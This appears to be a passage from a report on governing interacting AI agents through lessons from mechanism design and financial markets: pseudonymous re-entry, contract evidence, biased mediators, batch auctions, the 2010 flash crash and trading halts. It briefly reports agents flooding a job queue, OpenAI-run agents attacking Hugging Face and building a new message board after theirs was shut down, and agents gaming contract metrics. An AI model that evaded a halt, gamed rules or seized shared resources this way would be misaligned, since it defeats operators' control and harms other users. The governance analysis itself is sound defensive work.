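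Even there, software agents lack some of what made sanctions work in the villages. A farmer in Törbel had a name, land and neighbours he would meet for the rest of his life. An agent may exist for only one task, and its operator can start another under a new name. People also dislike losing their neighbours' respect, whereas an agent may treat a warning only as information about the chance of a fine. In other respects, agents are easier to govern than villagers because they can leave complete logs and a program can check every action at little cost, while a village had to pay someone to patrol.

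### Agents that start again under a new name

Reputation and escalating fines depend on offenders remaining identifiable. If an agent can defect and return under a new name, and others trust newcomers, it gets a payoff of 3 every round instead of 2. Copies of agents cause a related problem when agents vote on a contract or mediator, because an operator with ten agents may get ten votes.

One remedy is to make newcomers earn trust. Suppose established agents defect against a newcomer for its first two rounds, leaving it with 1 in each. If $\delta$ is 0.8, an agent that defects and starts again under a new identity gains 1 now but loses $0.8 + 0.64$, or 1.44, during its new probation. One round of probation would not be enough, because the agent would lose only 0.8. Honest newcomers also lose out during probation. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this loss in *The Social Cost of Cheap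 Pseudonyms* (2001) and suggested either charging for entry or giving each person a single identity that cannot be replaced.

A digital signature proves that two actions came from the holder of the same key, but it does not stop the holder from creating another key. Someone therefore has to limit how many identities each operator gets. John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a central authority to do this, one party can practically always pose as many different parties.

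A better solution is to attach the record and the penalty to the company or person operating the agent, who remains after the agent is gone. The operator could also leave a deposit that it forfeits if its agent defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, any deposit above 1 removes the gain from defecting, even if the agent never plays again. The simulated institution did not have this problem because it deducted fines from profits before the firms received them.

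### Contracts that depend on evidence

A contract can fine defection only if someone can establish that it happened. Suppose a checker catches a defector with probability $d$ and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability $a$. Defecting raises the expected fine by $(d-a)F$, where $F$ is the fine, so cooperation is the better choice only if

$$(d-a)F > 1$$

A fine of 1.5 is enough to deter defection when the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker catches 70% of defectors and wrongly flags 10% of cooperators, the fine has to exceed 1.67. If it flags defectors and cooperators equally often, no fine can deter defection.

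Raising the fine makes up for weak evidence, but honest agents lose more when they are wrongly accused. If the other party receives the money, it also gains a reason to fabricate evidence. Christoffersen and colleagues show that contracts can be much simpler when the result of a round reveals who deviated. Agents can therefore look for terms that make deviations easy to identify, such as "no more than 100 requests a minute", which can be checked in a server's log, rather than "reasonable effort". Goodhart's law is again a danger, since an agent may keep within the limit and still do harm that the contract does not measure.

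### Mediators that favour one side

A mediator decides for everyone who delegates to it, so whoever controls it can profit. Suppose it secretly works for agent B. When both agents delegate, it cooperates for both half the time, and the other half it cooperates for A and defects for B. A then averages 1, the same as if both had defected, so it has no clear reason to leave. B averages 2.5 and gets all the benefit of the mediation, while the total is 3.5 instead of the 4 they would get if the mediator always cooperated for both.

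Tewolde and colleagues require the mediator to publish its full plan in advance, so A can see the favouritism and refuse. This safeguard works only if A has a better mediator to turn to and can verify that the published plan is the one in use. Their mediators also had to choose the same action for every agent that delegated, which rules out such favouritism. That rule suits identical agents but not a shared computing budget, where some jobs matter more than others. A mediator there has to rank jobs, which gives it as much power over users as a team lead has.

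### The same tools can enforce a cartel

If "cooperate" means keeping prices high, each of the four mechanisms helps sellers overcharge. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this, and one of their games, the traveler's dilemma, illustrates it. They describe the game as two sellers undercutting each other. Full cooperation then means that neither seller cuts its price, and the game assigns no payoffs to the buyers.

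Real sellers have delegated pricing to a common third party. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential data and avoid competing. RealPage denied wrongdoing and later agreed to a settlement.

Sanctions can also serve a cartel. *Institutional AI* presents it as an advantage that others can reuse the governance graph by changing the signals it responds to. Sellers could therefore change the Oracle to detect firms that compete by producing more than the cartel wants, and then fine them.

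Courts have traditionally weakened cartels by refusing to enforce their contracts, so members could cheat without being sued. Software that holds deposits and pays them out automatically can enforce such contracts without a court. A platform that offers contracts or mediators to agents would therefore have to check who is outside each agreement and whether it harms them, and refuse agreements that fix prices.

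Written contracts make collusion easier for regulators to prove. When sellers match each other's prices, an investigator has to work out whether they are colluding or competing, but a contract that fines a seller for cutting prices is proof of an agreement. If regulators can read every contract on a platform, sellers who want to collude there will have to do so without contractual enforcement. They will have to rely on repeated interaction, which stops sustaining collusion when a seller no longer expects to be punished for cutting prices.

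## Batch auctions and trading halts in automated markets

Stock and futures exchanges impose rules on automated traders without needing the traders' agreement. Every order passes through the exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, so a change to the engine applies to every trader. Manheim mentioned redesigning financial markets as a possible remedy, and exchanges have tried several redesigns in markets where competing firms' algorithms trade.

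Most trading programs follow narrow rules, read numbers, and can do little except place, change and cancel orders, but they act within microseconds. Agents built on language models take seconds, but they can do far more kinds of things, including negotiating with other agents and reading a new rule to look for ways around it. Markets are therefore better evidence of how a rule changes incentives and feedback loops than of how language-model agents would respond to it.

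### Why being first pays

Most exchanges trade continuously, which means they process orders one at a time. If two orders offer the same price, the earlier one trades first.

Suppose a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell, is offering to sell 100 shares at £10.01 each. News that everyone sees at the same moment raises their value to £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and nine rivals send orders to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, a rival's order arrives first nine times in ten, and the market maker loses £4. To cover such losses, it has to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

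A rival that becomes a few microseconds faster than the rest wins the £4 every time, so all the rivals buy faster equipment. Once they all have it, their odds are the same as before, and they have spent the money for nothing. This is contention, and it is also a social dilemma because a firm that stops upgrading on its own will lose to faster rivals.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at the single price where supply meets demand. In the example, the market maker usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't, nine buyers compete for the same 100 shares and bid the price up to about £10.05, so the market maker loses almost nothing.

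Speed still matters if news arrives so late in the interval between auctions that only the fastest firms can react to it. If those firms are 10 microseconds faster than the rest and the interval is a tenth of a second, this happens with one piece of news in 10,000.

### What the races cost

Ordinary exchange data omits orders that arrived too late, so researchers could not see who lost a race to trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained these failed messages for the shares of 350 large British companies on the London Stock Exchange. The data covers 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

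Among the 100 largest companies, each share had about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute, and these races produced about 22% of the trading volume. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had arrived first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth lost money within a second. But the profits added up to 0.0053% of the value of all trading outside races. Investors paid a little over 0.03% to trade, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut this cost by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

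The race counts are direct measurements, but the 17% saving is a prediction from a model, and the worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange in one autumn. Budish also helped write the original proposal. Testing the prediction would require an exchange that has switched to batch auctions.

### Exchanges that slowed trading down

BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time* reported that Taiwan's stock exchange was the only large one that ran batch auctions throughout the regular trading day. The exchange shortened the interval between auctions over the years, reaching five seconds in December 2014 (Tseng, 2024, *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality, and Trading Volume*). It moved to continuous trading on March 23, 2020.

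Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that after Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading, the number of shares on offer more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is a large market maker that profits from continuous trading. The switch also came in the middle of the pandemic sell-off, when markets everywhere were about to calm down. Researchers who used a comparison group to remove such general changes found fewer shares on offer and higher trading costs after the switch. That favours batching, but Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart, so the result may not hold for intervals as short as a tenth of a second.

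The length of the interval also affects crashes. The blog post *株式の高頻度バッチオークションについて* (himaginary, 2019) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Ravi Jagannathan, who matched a given sequence of orders at different intervals. Auctions one second apart produced nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, while auctions one minute apart made price crashes much less severe. This method can't account for the different orders traders would probably have sent if they had known about the auctions. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that even the short intervals they proposed should make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer and computers would have time to finish their calculations.

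A speed bump is a milder measure that delays orders by a fixed or random time. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update certain resting orders before a faster trader can exploit them. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay most orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted certain orders from market makers, so that these firms could withdraw outdated offers before others traded on them. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen et al., 2017) found that this helped market makers on Alpha but raised costs elsewhere, because better-informed orders went to other exchanges. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Bank of Canada, 2018) found no effect on market-wide trading costs. Neither result suggests that one exchange acting alone can do much for a market with many exchanges.

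Jagannathan notes that batch auctions have not caught on and calls for experiments to find out why. Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim offer one explanation in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*: exchanges make money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to end the race for speed. When a venue's operator profits from the problem, a regulator may need to introduce the rule that is good for the group.

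AI agents that compete for places in a queue might benefit from the same change. In Anthropic's job queue, agents flooded the system with requests because asking more often gave them a better chance of getting in first. If the system collected requests for a minute and then drew lots among the agents that had asked, an agent would gain nothing by asking twice in that minute. The system would need a way to stop one operator from entering the draw under many names. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on language-model agents.

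### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Batching addresses waste, but interacting programs can also destabilize a market. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The details below come from MarketWatch's edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

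Investors were already nervous about European government debt when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program designed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand and with attention to the price.

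| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The company's program starts to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, which had bought some of the contracts, sell them again; the E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves; the E-mini falls by a further 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
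| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and then recovers |
| From about 2:45 | Many market makers withdraw from individual shares, some of which trade at a penny and others at $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

This could happen without any of the programs malfunctioning. In the seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The selling program set its selling speed by volume, so under the 9% rule it could sell about 2,400 more contracts because of that trading alone, twelve times as many as the high-frequency traders had absorbed. Volume normally rises when more people want to buy, but here it rose because programs were trying to get rid of the same contracts.

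A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) triggered the pause. It applied when orders would push the E-mini outside a permitted range of 6 points in either direction. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange, described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second. During the pause, traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*. In effect, it switched from continuous trading to a single batch auction and back.

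Slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) date the rebound to this pause, and the summary of the official report notes that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. But nobody can tell whether the price would have turned without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

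Individual shares had no common pause like the one that seems to have helped the E-mini, and firms' uncoordinated pauses made the crisis in those shares worse. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data and excessive risk. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed the buyers while sell orders kept arriving. For some of these orders, the only bids left were one-penny placeholders, which market makers post to meet their duty to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

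### The dispute over causes

The official account begins with the large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues, whose early analysis contributed to that account, found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

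Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, point instead to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy in a market where the price has dropped and sell in another where it hasn't, which spreads selling pressure across markets. When they stop, a large seller has to rely on buyers in one market. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence for this as suggestive.

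Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, later admitted placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel. On the day of the crash, these made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the market, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court order found that he contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. But his program cancelled its orders at 2:40 Eastern time, just before the steepest fall, so they were probably not the main cause.

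The CME's price-based halt responded to the size of the fall, so it would have paused trading whichever explanation was right. Preventing the next crash is harder without knowing the cause, since a ban on fake orders would not stop a clumsy but honest sale.

### Halts since 2010

Within weeks, regulators began a trial of trading halts for single shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all American exchanges paused trading in it for five minutes. From 2013, "limit up–limit down" replaced these halts. It sets a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for the largest companies, and blocks trades outside the band, which would have prevented the penny trades of 2010. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

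A separate rule stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day.

The single-share rule worked poorly on August 24, 2015. Prices dropped sharply at the opening, though not by the 7% needed for a market-wide halt. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They could not do this reliably while some of the holdings had stopped trading, and some funds briefly fell by more than 30% although their holdings had fallen much less. Halting parts of a connected system separately can disrupt the processes that keep them consistent. Exchanges later changed how they reopen shares after a pause.

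The market-wide halt did better in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered it on four days. Prices kept falling after some of the halts, but the market never reached the 13% limit and trading resumed in an orderly way. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had helped calm the market without causing harm. However, the group's members had designed or used the system, and it is not known how those four days would have gone without it.

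China's first market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect on January 4, 2016, fared much worse. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On January 7, it reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second only minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

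### The magnet effect

China's regulator blamed the magnet effect, in which people rush to trade before an approaching halt locks them out. This rush can itself trigger the halt.

A simple calculation shows what the effect depends on. Suppose an investor needs cash today, and the price is temporarily 1 lower than it should be. Waiting gains the investor 1 if the market stays open, but costs 5 if it closes for the day. If $p$ is the probability of a closure, selling immediately is better when

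$$5p > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{6}$$

Each investor who sells pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises $p$ for the others. Now suppose the halt lasts only a few minutes and costs the investor 0.5. Selling immediately is better only when $p$ is above two-thirds, so a rush is much less likely to start.

China's design was close to the worst case. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, whereas the first two American limits are six points apart. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, because China's currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The speed of the second fall on January 7 is hard to explain without the magnet effect, but these pressures make the effect's size impossible to measure.

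Theory and evidence disagree about how common the effect is. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues built a model in which the possibility of a market-wide halt makes prices more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found that prices accelerated toward the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, where a rush to escape a falling market should have been clearest.

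In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange. When a share there reached its limit, the exchange held an auction of about five minutes instead of shutting traders out for the day. The contrast with China fits the calculation above, though two markets can differ in many other ways. Studies of this kind also have trouble isolating the effect of a limit, since a price near its limit usually got there because of important news and might have kept moving in the same direction without one.

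Short, predictable halts that end with an auction therefore have the best record. But Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) that even though pauses in trading individual American shares helped traders find a new price, volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards.

### What it would take to halt AI agents

The CME could stop a crash in five seconds because it had four things: a venue that every trade passed through, a trigger set in advance, the authority to stop everyone, and a state in which trading could safely wait. AI agents often interact where some of these are missing. The table uses the three settings that Reid and colleagues distinguish:

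| Condition | One organisation runs all the agents | Several organisations share a platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common venue | Yes, if the agents can't get out of it | Only for what they do on the platform | No |
| Agreed trigger | The organisation can choose one | The platform's terms could set one | No |
| Authority to stop everyone | Yes | The platform can cut off access to its own services | No, each operator can stop only its own agents |
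| Safe paused state | Depends on the task | Depends on the task and on other firms' systems | Often unknown |

Even a single organisation can overestimate its control of the venue where its agents interact. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but shutting down their message board did not halt the agents, which built another. American regulators faced a similar problem because a share can trade on many exchanges. They solved it by making a pause in trading a single share apply on every exchange.

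A suitable trigger is also harder to find. An exchange can watch one price, while a group of agents may do harm through deleted files, unwanted payments or messages to strangers. But some warning signs are easy to count, such as requests per minute or total spending. Anthropic's job queue would have exceeded almost any limit on requests. A count can't detect every kind of failure, but in many settings a pause of a few seconds causes so little disruption that an operator could accept frequent false alarms.

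The paused state probably needs the most work. When an exchange stops, everybody still owns the same shares and money, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a clinic's agents cannot leave urgent patients waiting. One compromise is to follow the CME's pause, which blocked trades but let traders revise their orders. A platform for agents could block new payments and deletions while letting agents read, send messages, cancel plans and finish any step that would be dangerous to interrupt. The platform would also have to restart agents gradually, since identical agents that all resumed at once could overload the system again. Congestion control already uses random delays to prevent this.

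Without a common halt, operators will rely on their own emergency stops, as trading firms did in 2010. Suppose ten companies use agents to supply a hospital network with medicines, and each company's agents stop when prices jump. If all ten companies' agents stop together, the hospitals' orders go unfilled, even though every company has followed a sensible safety rule. Operators of essential services would need to agree in advance on who keeps working and at what minimum level.

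Language-model agents could also produce a magnet effect, because they can read the rule. If an agent learns that a shared budget will freeze at 90%, it has a reason to spend early. Short freezes that preserve each agent's place in the queue would weaken that reason.

Researchers have begun to propose such measures. Hammond and colleagues recommend learning from financial market regulation, and list ways to monitor and stabilise groups of adaptive agents as a research topic. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, includes circuit breakers among the safeguards for a proposed market where agents would trade with one another. Neither proposal includes test results. The simulated market in *Institutional AI* could suspend a single firm for colluding, but had no way to halt the whole market.

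No published experiment appears to have compared groups of language-model agents with and without a common halt. The shared energy reserve studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would be a good place to start, because the agents drained it when they could have preserved it. An experimenter could suspend withdrawals for one round whenever the reserve fell below a set level, and tell only some of the groups about the rule beforehand. If the informed groups withdrew more than the others as the reserve approached that level, AI agents would be showing the magnet effect too.
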